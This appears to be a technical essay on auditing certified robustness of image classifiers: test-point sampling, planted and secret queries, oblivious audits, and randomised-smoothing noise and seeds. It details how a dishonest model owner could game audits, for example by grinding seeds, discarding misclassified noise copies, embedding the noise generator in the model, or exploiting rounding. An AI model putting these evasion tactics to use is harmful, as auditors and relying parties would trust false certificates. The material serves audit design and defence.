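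The auditor has to set the pass mark above the certified accuracy that the certificate will guarantee. Suppose the owner claims a certified accuracy of at least 60%, so that t = 40%. Under the rule above, a model passes with 58% on 10,000 points, which rules out only a true certified accuracy below 56%. To guarantee 60%, the auditor has to require 62% on the sample, and an honest owner needs a true certified accuracy of about 64% to be nearly sure of passing. With randomised smoothing, allowing for false certificates at α = 0.001 lowers the guarantee by at most another 0.1 percentage points.

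Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure rate, it requires more test points than necessary. For a failure rate near 56%, the normal approximation gives the same protection with about 6,300 points instead of 10,000. The reduction is larger when the acceptable failure rate is close to zero, because the results then vary much less from sample to sample. An exact binomial bound, the kind that Cohen and colleagues use for counting votes, takes this lower variation into account and is easy to compute.

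The saving matters because certification is slow. At the ImageNet speed Cohen and colleagues reported, 10,000 points take almost 13 days on one graphics card and 40,000 take 51 days. For the CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 verification competition, the timeouts alone would take more than 16 days if one machine ran them one at a time. An auditor with a smaller budget can test fewer points and state the wider margin, which is more honest than certifying 500 points and omitting the margin.

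The zero-knowledge version looks impractical for smoothing at this scale. With 100,000 votes at each of 10,000 points, the owner would have to prove a billion model calls, which would take more than 30 years of computing even at one second per call. Luck and colleagues' theorem covers any property that a test on a finite sample approximates well enough, including certified accuracy, but they work out only accuracy and one measure of fairness. To check robustness, an auditor will nearly always need the weights.

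A single figure for all inputs can also hide a weak class. A driving system might reach 60% overall while being robust at nearly every road sign but few pedestrians. If the certificate covers each of ten classes separately, a sample of 10,000 has only about 1,000 points per class, and the margin δ at the same error bound grows from 2 to 6.3 percentage points. An auditor who cares about one class should draw more points from it and report its result separately.

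A customer's own input is a test point that neither the owner nor the auditor chooses. FairProof, one of the three schemes that Luck and colleagues found resistant to forged data, gives each customer a separate certificate for the input that customer sends. It certifies fairness, but a service could certify a robustness radius for each query in the same way. Nobody would then have to choose representative test points. However, the service would have to run a certification for every query, and nobody could judge the model before it went into service.

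### Random points or clever ones

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies whether well-chosen test points could replace a large random sample when an auditor has a limited budget and can only send queries. The owner announces the type of model it uses, for example decision trees, and answers the auditor's queries truthfully. After the audit, it may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers on the audited points. The paper measures how far the owner could change the model's demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the rate of positive answers. Demographic parity ranges from −1 to 1, so the largest possible change is 2.

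They prove that if the owner's type of model can fit any set of answers, the possible change is 2 minus the sum of the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. An auditor who has queried 10% of both groups leaves room for a change of 1.8. The result doesn't depend on which inputs the auditor picked or whether it adapted later queries to earlier answers, because such a model's answer to one input gives no information about its answer to another. No strategy therefore does better than random sampling. They extend the result to models that fit any training set of a limited size and still make few errors elsewhere, as many large models do.

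Experiments on three tabular datasets compared 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees, with an audit of 10% of each dataset. The better a configuration could fit random labels, the more room the owner had to change the model after the audit. This room came close to its maximum of 2 for the most flexible models on two of the datasets, while linear models and perceptrons left very little on the larger datasets. The experiments did not include deep neural networks, but the same conclusion seems likely to apply to them because they often fit random labels too.

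Godinot and colleagues hope that the result will persuade regulators to demand more than query access. The result is less discouraging for an auditor who already has a commitment to the model, because the owner can no longer switch models. The Hoeffding bound then holds for a random sample, and the number of points needed for a given margin does not depend on how many possible inputs there are. An auditor with the weights can still find faults by searching for inputs where the model is weak. But those inputs are not typical, so they must stay out of the sample used to compute the certified accuracy.

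### Points the auditor keeps secret

An auditor who runs the test never needs to show the owner the test points. Secret points are most useful for checking a claim that nearly every input passes, because a few are enough to refute it.

Suppose the model fails on a share e of all inputs. A random point passes with probability 1 − e, and k independent points all pass with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance that at least one of them exposes the model is therefore

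1 − (1 − e)^k.

With e = 5%, 59 points give a chance of 95.2%, and 58 points just miss 95%.

| True failure rate | Points for a 95% chance of detection | Points for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 10 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At small failure rates, the number for 95% is close to 3 divided by e.

A model with a failure rate of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 points. Passing all of them doesn't mean that the model never fails, or that its failure rate is below 5% with 95% probability. Honest owners can also fail the test. A model that fails on 1% of inputs, which may be acceptable, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 tries. If the owner claims only 60% certified accuracy, a single failure doesn't refute the claim, and the auditor has to estimate the share of certified points with a larger sample.

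The points also have to be independent. Fifty-nine frames from the same video are closer to one point than to 59, because a model that is robust at one frame is probably robust at the next. As with certified accuracy, timeouts count as failures.

### When the owner answers the queries

An auditor without the weights has to send its test points to the owner's system, so the owner can see them before answering. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta monitored which keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators saw a library that looked free of scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

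An owner who knows the audit queries often needs to alter very few answers. To hide a one-percentage-point difference between two equally large groups in an audit of 400 queries, it has to change only two answers. In randomised smoothing, changing 1% of the votes for a test point can raise its certified radius to the maximum.

One defence is to plant queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the owner alters m of n answers, each planted query has a chance of m/n of being among them. Godinot and colleagues add a factor q for the probability that the owner fails to recognise a planted query, which gives a detection chance of

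1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

for k planted queries. If the owner recognises none of them, q is 1, and the formula is the same as for secret points with e = m/n. For the smoothing example, m/n is 1%, so the auditor needs 299 planted queries for a 95% chance of catching the owner. If q is 0.8, it needs 373.

Such queries are harder to prepare for a robustness audit. Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor can get the known answers from human labellers or from the owner's public service. Human labels won't work here, because an owner who wants to look robust replaces wrong answers with correct ones, which match the labels. The auditor needs the model's real answers, including its mistakes, so it has to pose as a customer and send noisy images through the public service. Few customers send images with Gaussian noise, so the owner may well recognise these queries, and q might then be close to zero.

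Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that hides from the owner which queries count toward the audit. The owner and the auditor first agree on a large candidate set. The owner runs its model on every candidate, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a short digest that commits it to the table. The auditor then picks a random subset of the candidates as its audit set and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing to the database's holder which entry it was. One lookup took 1.09 milliseconds in a table of 128 KiB and about 3.6 seconds in a table of 8 GiB.

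Because the owner doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to alter answers across the whole candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following number of changes is enough to pass with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for the owner's risk of failing:

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min.

Here d is the true difference between the two groups on the candidate set, ε is the tolerated difference, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set. Suppose 400 of 2,000 candidates are audited, the groups are equal in size, and d exceeds ε by one percentage point. The owner can then get a 95% chance of passing with about 220 changes, compared with the two it needed in an open audit.

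The comparison somewhat overstates the protocol's advantage. The theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, so the owner may manage with fewer, although the text presents it as a minimum. Most of the 220 changes come from the square-root term, which makes the owner nearly certain to pass. An owner who accepts roughly an even chance of passing needs only about ten changes. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so planted queries would catch this owner no more often than in an open audit.

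The same caution applies to the reported experiments, which used credit records, COMPAS and a collection of social media posts. Godinot and colleagues assumed that the owner hides half the difference between the groups, and calculated the detection chances from their formulas without running an attack. The chance of detection roughly doubled in most cases. With 50 planted queries, it rose from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS, from 20% to 36% for gender in the credit data, and from 1.5% to 2.8% for language in the posts. But all seven reported counts match an owner who removes the whole difference in the candidate set, which doubles the share of altered answers. An owner who removed only half would alter the same share as before.

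Godinot and colleagues expect the method to work for any measure if one can bound the effect of changing a single answer. Certified accuracy qualifies, because changing the result at one of n points moves it by 1/n. They acknowledge that the owner still knows the whole candidate set and knows that an audit is under way. It could therefore fill the entire table with answers from a more robust model than the one it sells. Concealing the audit set prevents the owner from tailoring its answers to that set, which is useful when the auditor has no better access. But the auditor still needs the weights or a proof of inference to make sure the right model is answering.

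### How reuse gives the points away

Collecting and labelling 10,000 fresh points for every audit is expensive, so auditors will want to reuse them. Reuse is unsafe in the commit-sample-prove protocol because the owner sees the points in the second step. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit can hardly be secure if the auditor reuses a test set after the owner has learned a substantial part of it. They suggest collecting new data regularly, testing on customers' queries during operation, or using secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data.

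If the owner never sees the points, it can still learn about them from its scores. Machine-learning competitions have long had this problem, since participants submit again and again to a leaderboard based on the same hidden test set. Suppose there are two possible answers and the owner submits k models that answer at random. Some score slightly above 50% by luck, which means that they happen to agree with the hidden labels a little more often than not. The owner reverses the answers of those below 50% and combines all k by majority vote. The result is still a random guesser on new inputs, but its expected score on the n hidden points is about

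Φ(0.8·√(k/n)).

With n = 10,000, a thousand submissions raise the score to about 60%, while ten raise it to only about 51%. This leak is serious in a competition with thousands of entries, but much less worrying in an audit that keeps a register of attempts, each of which takes days of computing.

The auditor can shrink the leak further by announcing only "pass" or "fail" and retiring the points after the first pass. An owner preparing its third attempt has then heard only "fail" twice. It could have decided beforehand which model to submit in that case, so the whole series of models was in effect fixed before the first test. The chance that any unacceptable model in the series passes is then at most the number of attempts times the chance that a single one passes. For ten attempts with 10,000 points and a margin of 0.02, that is less than 0.7%. The argument fails if the owner learns anything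 else, such as the exact score or which images failed.

That is awkward because an owner whose model fails has good reason to ask which points it failed on. The auditor can disclose some of those points and remove them from the pool, or test the model on a separate set reserved for feedback.

Statisticians have developed more flexible rules for the same problem. With a reusable holdout, an analyst measures a result on visible data, and the keeper of the hidden data confirms it if the hidden data roughly agree. If they disagree, the keeper gives a different figure with random noise added. The keeper can do this only a fixed number of times before it has to replace the data. Some leaderboards publish a new score only if it beats the previous best by a minimum margin. Both rules were meant for people who need detailed feedback many times. An auditor who only decides whether to issue a certificate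 can usually do without them.

Even so, points can leak in ways that no formula covers, for example through an employee who changes jobs or a contractor who labelled the images. The auditor can check for leaks by also testing each model on new points and comparing the two results, though detecting a difference takes a fairly large number of points. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new points and a certified accuracy near 60%, chance alone produces differences of about two percentage points, so a gap of five is suspicious but a gap of three is not.

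### Showing that the auditor drew the points fairly

Secret selection lets the auditor influence the result. An owner who fails may complain that the auditor picked unusually hard inputs, and a relying party may fear that a friendly auditor picked easy ones. The auditor can address both concerns by giving up control over which points are drawn.

Before the audit, the auditor numbers the points in its pool, hashes each one with its own salt and publishes the list of hashes. It also commits to a random number. The owner then sends the auditor a commitment to its model and a random number of its own. The auditor now reveals its number, and a hash of the two numbers determines which entries on the list form the test set. Neither side can predict or control the draw as long as at least one of them chose its number at random. Afterwards the auditor reveals the points and salts behind the entries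 it used, so anyone can check them against the published list. The rest of the pool stays secret. A public source of randomness could replace the two numbers.

An auditor that doesn't like the draw might refuse to reveal its number and start again, so the rules should treat a refusal as a breach. Kang and others propose a similar scheme, which Luck and colleagues judged resistant to forged data. The owner commits to the model, the customer commits to the test set, and both deposit money. If the owner fails to prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the customer pays for the service.

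Even a fair draw gives an unfair test if the pool is unfair, and the owner cannot tell from the hashes how the auditor filled it. In the oblivious protocol, both sides see the candidates and can ask for additions or removals until they agree that the set is representative. But an owner who has seen the whole pool can prepare for it, so this is safe only if the owner has already committed to its model. Alternatively, the two sides can agree in advance on how the auditor will collect the points, such as which cameras, which months and how many images per class, without the owner seeing any of them. The auditor publishes this description with the certificate, and the owner can dispute individual labels once the points are open. Relying parties also need the description, because accuracy certified on summer photographs is weak evidence of how the model will perform in winter.

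## Drawing the random noise for probabilistic certificates

A deterministic verifier needs no randomness once the test points exist, but randomised smoothing still needs noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so making 100,000 noisy copies of it takes 307 million random numbers. A pseudo-random generator computes these from one seed, and normally nobody checks them afterwards. Whoever chooses the seed or supplies the generator therefore decides which noisy copies the model classifies.

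An owner who controls the noise can cheat by drawing proper Gaussian noise with many seeds and reporting only the best run (seed grinding). The owner can also draw noise that is not Gaussian or is weaker than claimed, which invalidates the formula for the certified radius. Seed grinding gains little when the number of votes is large, but false noise can multiply the reported radius.

### Keeping the best of many seeds

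If the model assigns the winning class to 90% of all possible noisy copies of a test point, the point's true radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.282σ. An honest run with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 gives about 90,000 votes for that class. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share is then 0.897, so the certified radius is 1.265σ, which leaves a safety margin of 0.017σ against a lucky draw.

An owner who tries 1,000 seeds will typically find one with about 90,300 votes, which gives 1.282σ, almost exactly the true radius. This is because the margin covers luck that occurs once in 1,000 runs, which is about how lucky the best of 1,000 runs is. Grinding invalidates the stated confidence, since by the retry formula the chance that the best run overstates the radius is up to 63% instead of 0.1%. But the overstatement itself is tiny. Even a million seeds would bring the owner only to about 1.292σ, less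 than 1% above the true radius, and at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, that would take a graphics card three and a half years for one ImageNet image.

The margin is wider with fewer votes, so the owner has more to recover. The true radius is 1.282σ in every row of this table.

| Votes per point (n) | Typical honest run | Typical best of 1,000 seeds | Gain from grinding |
|---|---|---|---|
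| 100 | 0.756σ | 1.241σ | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1.114σ | 1.284σ | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.229σ | 1.283σ | 4% |
| 100,000 | 1.265σ | 1.282σ | 1% |

With 100 votes, the result is also more likely to be badly wrong. The best of 1,000 runs has a 27% chance of giving the winning class at least 99 votes, and 99 votes give a radius of 1.349σ, about 5% too large. A unanimous run gives 1.500σ, 17% too large, and an owner who tries 10,000 seeds has a 23% chance of getting one. But 1,000 runs of 100 votes take as much computation as a single run of 100,000, which would have given the owner 1.265σ without grinding. The owner has a reason to grind at small n only if the audit rules limit n, so the auditor should set n high.

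The effect on certified accuracy is smaller still. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) reports certified accuracy of 60.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.8% at radius 0.75 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.25 and n = 100,000. For a model like this, an owner who tries 1,000 seeds for each point and keeps the best adds about 0.4 percentage points to the figure at radius 0.5. If the owner can choose only one seed for a whole run of 10,000 points, lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel out and the gain is less than 0.1 percentage points. An auditor should therefore derive the noise for all points from a single seed.

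An auditor can also allow for grinding in advance by lowering α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off among α, the chance of wrongly denying robustness, and the number of votes. If the owner could have tried a million seeds, setting α to 10⁻⁹ keeps the total chance of a false radius to at most 0.001. For the example point with 100,000 votes, this lowers an honest owner's radius from 1.265σ to 1.249σ, and about four times as many votes would restore the old margin. With 100 votes, the same change cuts the radius from 0.756σ to about 0.33σ.

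### Noise that is not Gaussian

The formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) depends on how much the noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap. For Gaussian noise, this overlap has a simple closed form. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that other distributions need their own bounds. If an owner draws other noise but still uses the Gaussian formula, no theorem guarantees the result.

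The crudest way for the owner to cheat is to draw Gaussian noise with a smaller standard deviation than the stated σ. Suppose the boundary to the next class is flat and lies at a distance D from the test point. With noise of standard deviation s, the winning class gets a share Φ(D/s) of the votes, and the formula with the stated σ then gives a radius of D·σ/s, apart from the safety margin. If the owner states σ = 0.25 but uses s = 0.125, this radius is 2D, although an attacker needs to move the point only a distance D to reach the boundary.

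Dahiya and colleagues tested subtler changes. They used the CIFAR-10 network that Cohen and colleagues had published, with σ = 0.25, and certified 500 test images using 10,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. First they replaced the Gaussian noise with four other distributions. Then they altered the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, so that it occasionally changed one bit of a 64-bit number. This made the noise skewed, heavy-tailed or light-tailed, at four strengths each. For each image that the clean and altered procedures assigned to the same class, they divided the altered radius by the clean one.

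| Distortion | Setting | Images with more than twice the clean radius | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | crudest | 18% | 81.24 |
| Skewed | subtlest | 5% | 18.11 |
| Heavy-tailed | crudest | 16% | 40.70 |
| Heavy-tailed | subtlest | 4% | 6.05 |
| Light-tailed | crudest | 2% | 2.10 |
| Light-tailed | subtlest | 0% | 1.95 |

Their abstract reports inflation of up to 81 times, a figure that comes from a single image at the crudest skewed setting, where every noise value is positive. With 10,000 copies, no radius can exceed about 3.2σ, or 0.80, so that image's clean radius must have been below 0.01, meaning the clean procedure barely certified it. When Dahiya and colleagues drew noise of the same all-positive shape directly, without altering the generator, the largest ratio was 76, so the figure depends on the draw. The maxima for light-tailed noise are also unreliable. At one setting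 the largest ratio is reported as 1.06, yet 1% of the images are reported to have a ratio between 1.5 and 2.

The share of images with a doubled radius is a better measure of the harm. This share is 18% at the crudest skewed setting, but an auditor could notice that tampering from the answers alone. Of the 374 images that the clean procedure classified correctly, the altered one got 73 wrong and abstained on 14. At the subtlest skewed setting, it got 4 wrong and abstained on 7, which nobody would notice. That setting still more than doubled the radius for one image in twenty, although it lowered the radius for about a third of the images.

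The average and spread of the noise probably matter more than its shape. A vote depends on the combined effect of noise on thousands of pixel values, and such sums look nearly Gaussian whatever the noise on each value. The results from replacing the Gaussian noise with other distributions fit this. The Laplace noise had a larger standard deviation than the Gaussian, 0.354, and lowered the radius for 80% of the images. The uniform noise had a smaller one, 0.144, and more than doubled the radius for 28%.

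Independent researchers do not seem to have repeated these experiments. Dahiya and colleagues released their altered version of NumPy, but the one test in its instructions only redraws the plots of the distorted noise and doesn't reproduce the inflated radii. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) cites the attack as an example and builds a defence around it, but doesn't rerun it. Repeating the experiments would take few resources, since the model is public and the certification needs about 2 GB of graphics memory.

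### What randomness tests can detect

The US standards institute NIST publishes 15 statistical tests that look for patterns in long strings of bits from random number generators. Dahiya and colleagues conclude that, at their default settings, these tests miss the tampering. They tested 1,000 strings of a million bits from each generator, of which a good generator should pass at least 980 in each test. The untouched NumPy generator passed about 990, and three tests caught every altered version.

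| Test | Subtlest skewed noise | Subtlest heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency (equal numbers of ones and zeros) | 299 passes | 309 passes |
| Cumulative sums (no drift towards either) | 322 passes | 323 passes |
| Runs (stretches of equal bits have the expected lengths) | 805 passes | 233 passes |

The pass rates fell clearly only with strings longer than 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits, so a tester who uses strings of that length will see nothing wrong. But an auditor has no reason to use short strings, since certifying one image in this experiment used about 31 million random numbers, or two billion bits.

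Testing the noise after its conversion to Gaussian values is often easier. At the subtlest skewed setting, about 60% of the noise values are positive, which makes the noisy copies around ten brightness steps brighter on average. Averaging 1,000 noise values would reveal this. Dahiya and colleagues tried six standard tests of normality, and all six began to reject the skewed noise at 100 values. The tests took between 100 and 10,000 values to reject light-tailed noise, which fails the frequency test completely. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing both the bits and about 100,000 of the converted values.

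One run of one test is weak evidence. In a single Shapiro-Wilk test on 5,000 values, the subtlest heavy-tailed noise got a p-value of 0.045 and passed at NIST's threshold of 0.01, although repeated tests on much smaller samples exposed it. Conversely, the untouched generator failed one of the six tests at 100,000 values. The auditor should repeat each test many times and run a trusted generator through the same procedure for comparison, which would also expose faults in the test setup. In Dahiya and colleagues' results, the Mersenne Twister, an older generator that many programs still use, failed the frequency test on all 1,000 strings. A working Mersenne Twister produces ones and zeros in roughly equal numbers, so an error in exporting the bits seems more likely than a fault in the generator.

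A generator can look perfectly random and still let an observer work out its next number, so passing the tests proves little about security. Dahiya and colleagues describe NumPy's default generator as cryptographically secure because it passes, but Prabhu and colleagues correctly state that none of NumPy's generators is. NIST itself regards the tests as only a first step in judging a generator. Prabhu and colleagues also surveyed the main machine-learning frameworks and found none that runs such tests on its generators. Most check only that the same seed gives the same output and that the values lie in the expected range.

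### When the owner does the tampering

The attacker in Dahiya and colleagues' study is an outsider who has to hide from the owner as well. The study cites a real precedent, the generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA weakened and the security company RSA then used by default. Such an attacker can alter the generator but cannot see the model's votes, so the distortion has to be general.

An owner has more freedom. It can give the auditor a clean generator to test and use another for the certification, so the auditor has to test the numbers that produced the votes. The owner can also choose noise that suits its model. Suppose the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a test point correctly. The owner draws about 111,000 copies, throws away the 11,000 that the model gets wrong and submits the rest as its 100,000. The vote is then unanimous, and the certified radius rises from 1.265σ to 3.81σ.

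This noise would pass the tests in the previous section. If the boundary is flat and all pixel values affect it about equally, discarding the misclassified copies shifts the average of each value by about 0.0035σ, some up and some down. A test that pools 100,000 values cannot detect a shift that small. A test that compares whole noise vectors could, but the owner might find another way to select copies that this test misses.

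Statistical tests are therefore useful when somebody else has altered an honest owner's tools. If the owner is dishonest, the auditor needs to fix the noise in advance so that only one sequence is correct. Anyone can then recompute the sequence and detect even one discarded noise sample. The auditor still needs evidence that the owner used that noise when counting the model's votes.

### Rounding errors

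Even if nobody tampers with the noise, it can be wrong because computers store numbers with limited precision. Voráček and Hein illustrate this with a toy eight-bit format, in which adding −4.5 to 6.5 gives 2 and adding the next larger number, −4.25, gives 2.25. No number added to 6.5 gives 2.125, although 2.125 exists in the format. A classifier that receives 2.125 can therefore rule out that its input is a noisy copy of 6.5.

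The same thing happens with the 32-bit numbers that most models use. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that checks whether its input could be a noisy copy of one particular value, 210/255. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around that value and would have certified 1.9 with the Clopper-Pearson bound. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.82 away.

For images the effect is stronger because the check can use every pixel value. They built a classifier that recognises noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 test images and gets a unanimous vote at each test image, which certifies a radius of 3.8 at σ = 1. When they raised 512 random values of an image by one brightness step, a change with an ℓ2 length below 0.09, the share of votes fell to 20% or less. After grouping the ten classes into two, they also proved that one classifier can have a certified radius of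 3 at each of the first 1,000 test images and an adversarial example within a distance of 1 of each.

The theorem fails because it assumes that the noise distributions around two neighbouring images overlap heavily. Voráček and Hein changed an image's values by no more than two brightness steps, choosing the changes so that a noisy copy of the first image had at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. If the classifier can be any function, 100,000 votes at one image then give almost no information about its neighbour.

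A company could combine the trick with a normal network that handles all other inputs, so customers would not notice. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test and ran cleaner during it. Their version works only if the company knows the test images, so drawing fresh points after the commitment prevents it. The risk to honest owners seems small. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, correcting the rounding problem changed no certified accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two images out of 500.

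In an earlier study, Jin and others claimed to find adversarial examples inside certified radii and attributed them to rounding. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They point out that the attack tried many candidate inputs and accepted the first for which a simple majority of sampled votes was wrong. With enough candidates, some will get a wrong majority by chance, just as some seeds do. An auditor who searches for counterexamples to a smoothed classifier should confirm each with fresh noise and a confidence bound.

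Their remedy avoids adding rounded noise to an image altogether. It assumes only a source of fair coin tosses and works as follows.

1. The owner puts a rounding step in front of the network, so that the network sees only whole brightness steps. This step becomes part of the classifier that the certificate covers.
2. Each noisy value can now take only a limited number of results. A program computes the exact probability of each from the normal distribution, using arithmetic of arbitrary precision.
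3. The generator draws a random 64-bit integer for each value, and a table shows which result it stands for.

The program computes the table only once, which took four to six minutes. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that at least one value differs from an ideal draw is below 4 in a million, and the procedure can count any doubtful copy as a vote against the class. This method gives the classifier built around 210/255 a correct radius of 0.6.

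The method adds almost no time if all images share one set of noise. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. With fresh noise for every image it took 31.7 seconds, and for ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, 129 seconds instead of 8.65. Sharing noise leaves each certificate as reliable as before, but the errors are no longer independent. Over 10,000 points, the expected number of false certificates is still at most ten, but one unlucky draw could produce hundreds. Any correction to certified accuracy that assumes independent errors then fails, and grinding a single seed becomes more effective because one lucky draw can help many points. Auditors should use fresh noise if they have enough compute. Otherwise, they should at least never use the same noise for two models, because the second owner may have seen it.

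The method needs inputs that lie on a grid, as 8-bit images do. For real-valued measurements, the auditor can round the input first and subtract the rounding distance from the radius. With 3,072 values on a grid with spacing 1/1000, this reduces the radius by at most about 0.028.

### Fixing the generator

A seed determines the noise only if the auditor also fixes how the seed is turned into noise. According to Prabhu and colleagues, PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister generator on CPUs and Philox on GPUs, so the same seed gives different noise on the two. An owner who can choose among three generators, four methods of turning bits into Gaussian values and ten ways of dividing the copies into batches can try 120 combinations with a single seed. The rules should name one generator, one conversion method and the order in which the numbers are assigned to test points, copies and pixel values.

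A cryptographic generator is the safest choice. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks on Philox and Threefry that take little compute. Between them, these two generators are used in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Nobody seems to have built a model that exploits these weaknesses to win votes. But a model might recognise a pattern common to all the output of a weak generator and behave well only on that noise. Even a perfectly random seed would not prevent this.

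Prabhu and colleagues consider cryptographic generators too slow for machine learning in general, while Alich and colleagues found that their secure replacement has a negligible effect on overall workloads. Generator speed matters less for smoothing because the model calls take most of the time. At 64 bits per value, 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image need about 2.5 GB of random data. One processor core with built-in encryption instructions produces that in about a second, while the model's votes on the copies take almost ten seconds.

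Converting integers to noise by looking them up in the table from Voráček and Hein's method also gives the same result on every machine, so two parties can compare their noise bit for bit. Most standard methods instead compute logarithms, square roots or cosines, whose last digits can differ between software libraries.

The auditor can then test its own tools without statistics, because a fixed generator has exactly one correct output for each seed. The auditor runs two independently written programs on the same seed and compares the results. This detects even one changed bit in 307 million numbers, unless both programs contain the same alteration. The comparison also protects the honest owner in Dahiya and colleagues' scenario, because an attacker would have to tamper with both programs in the same way.

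### Choosing the seed

Nobody should know the noise seed before the owner has committed to the model. An owner who knows it can build the noise generator into the model, which then subtracts each of the 100,000 noise vectors from its input. Only the vector that was added leaves a clean image, so the model can recover the original, classify it and give all its noisy copies the same answer. Every image that the model can classify without noise then gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ. The owner doesn't need to know the test points to do this.

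In the simplest arrangement, the auditor draws 256 random bits after the commitment and derives all the noise from them. This stops the owner from grinding or preparing for the noise, unless the auditor habitually uses a seed such as 0 or 42. A relying party has to trust the auditor, who could try many seeds in private to help a client pass. The owner can also abort the audit with an excuse after seeing the result. The rules should count this as a failure, as with the test points.

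A joint coin toss removes the need to trust the auditor's choice of seed. The toss that picks the test points can also supply the seed, if the hash for the points and the hash for the noise include different labels.

The party that opens its commitment last learns the seed before the other and can refuse to open if it dislikes the outcome. No protocol between only two parties removes this advantage completely. If the owner opens last, it can run the whole certification privately before deciding whether to open, and each refusal that the auditor forgives gives the owner another draw. It is therefore better for the auditor to open last, because it has less to gain from a good result. It is also better to publish any refusal.

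The owner can also predict the result of the toss if both sides commit to numbers and the seed is the bitwise difference (XOR) of the two. The owner can copy the auditor's commitment, wait for the auditor to open it and then repeat the same opening, which makes the seed zero every time. Hashing the two numbers together instead of taking their XOR prevents this, as does rejecting identical commitments.

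Related protocols exist for differential privacy, which also depends on correctly sampled noise. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the party making the claim and the party checking it jointly generate noise from an agreed distribution, and a commitment keeps the result hidden. Privacy requires this because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it. Robustness audits don't require hidden noise, so a public seed does the same job with less overhead.

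A randomness beacon can supply the randomness instead of the owner or the auditor. NIST runs one that publishes 512 random bits every minute. The owner registers its commitment first, and the seed comes from a value the beacon publishes later. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies the same sequence to training. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data, and public time-stamped random bits then determine the order in which training goes through the data.

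Even with a beacon, the owner can cheat if the rules are loose. If the owner can choose a beacon value after the fact, it has 1,440 to pick from each day, so the rules must specify in advance which value to use, for instance the first one at least ten minutes after registration. The owner could also backdate its commitment if it records the time itself, so the auditor or a public log has to do so.

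The owner can also register 1,000 commitments to the same model with different salts. If the seed is a hash of the beacon value and the commitment, each commitment gets different noise, and the owner can submit the one with the best result. Leaving the commitment out of the hash solves this, because all the commitments then get the same noise. Slightly altered copies of the model would get nearly the same votes on that noise, so the owner would gain little by choosing among them. A register of attempts is still needed to catch an owner who waits for the next beacon value and commits again. The relying party also has to trust the beacon's operator not to reveal values early, and hashing together values from two operators reduces that risk.

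A verifiable random function lets the auditor produce seeds on its own without being able to choose them. It works like a hash function with a secret key. For each input, the key holder computes an output and a short proof, and anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check that this is the only possible output. Without the secret key, nobody can predict the output. The auditor publishes its public key once and computes each seed from the owner's model commitment, so repeated requests for the same commitment give the same seed.

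An auditor that could create a new key for each audit could try keys until one gave a favorable result, so it has to register its key before it sees any model. The owner should never hold the secret key, whether directly or through a leak from the auditor, because it could then privately compute the seeds for thousands of salted commitments and submit the best. Even without the key, the owner can submit one commitment after another to the auditor, so the register has to count each of these as an attempt too.

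The last option is to compute the seed from a plain hash of the model file, the claim and the test points. This needs no second party, and anyone who has the files can recompute the seed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a hash can replace the public random bits in their protocol under a slightly stronger assumption about the hash function. The owner can't build the noise into its model, because any change to the model changes the seed, provided the hash covers every file the owner can alter, including preprocessing code. The owner could predict a seed hashed from only the model's name and version number.

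With a hashed seed, the owner can secretly try many seeds until one gives the result it wants. It changes the last digit of one weight, gets a new seed, runs the certification and repeats, and only the final version appears in the register. Each try requires a full certification, so setting α = 10⁻⁹, which allows for a million tries, is enough in practice. A hashed seed is suitable only with many votes per point and such a strict α, for instance when an owner publishes a certificate without an auditor.

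If the weights or the noise settings must stay secret, the owner can prove that it converted the seed into noise correctly. *PAC to the Future* (2026) does this for another privacy method. A program derives Gaussian noise deterministically from a seed, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the noise follows from the seed and a hidden, committed covariance matrix. The proof doesn't show where the seed came from, so it has to be combined with one of the methods above.

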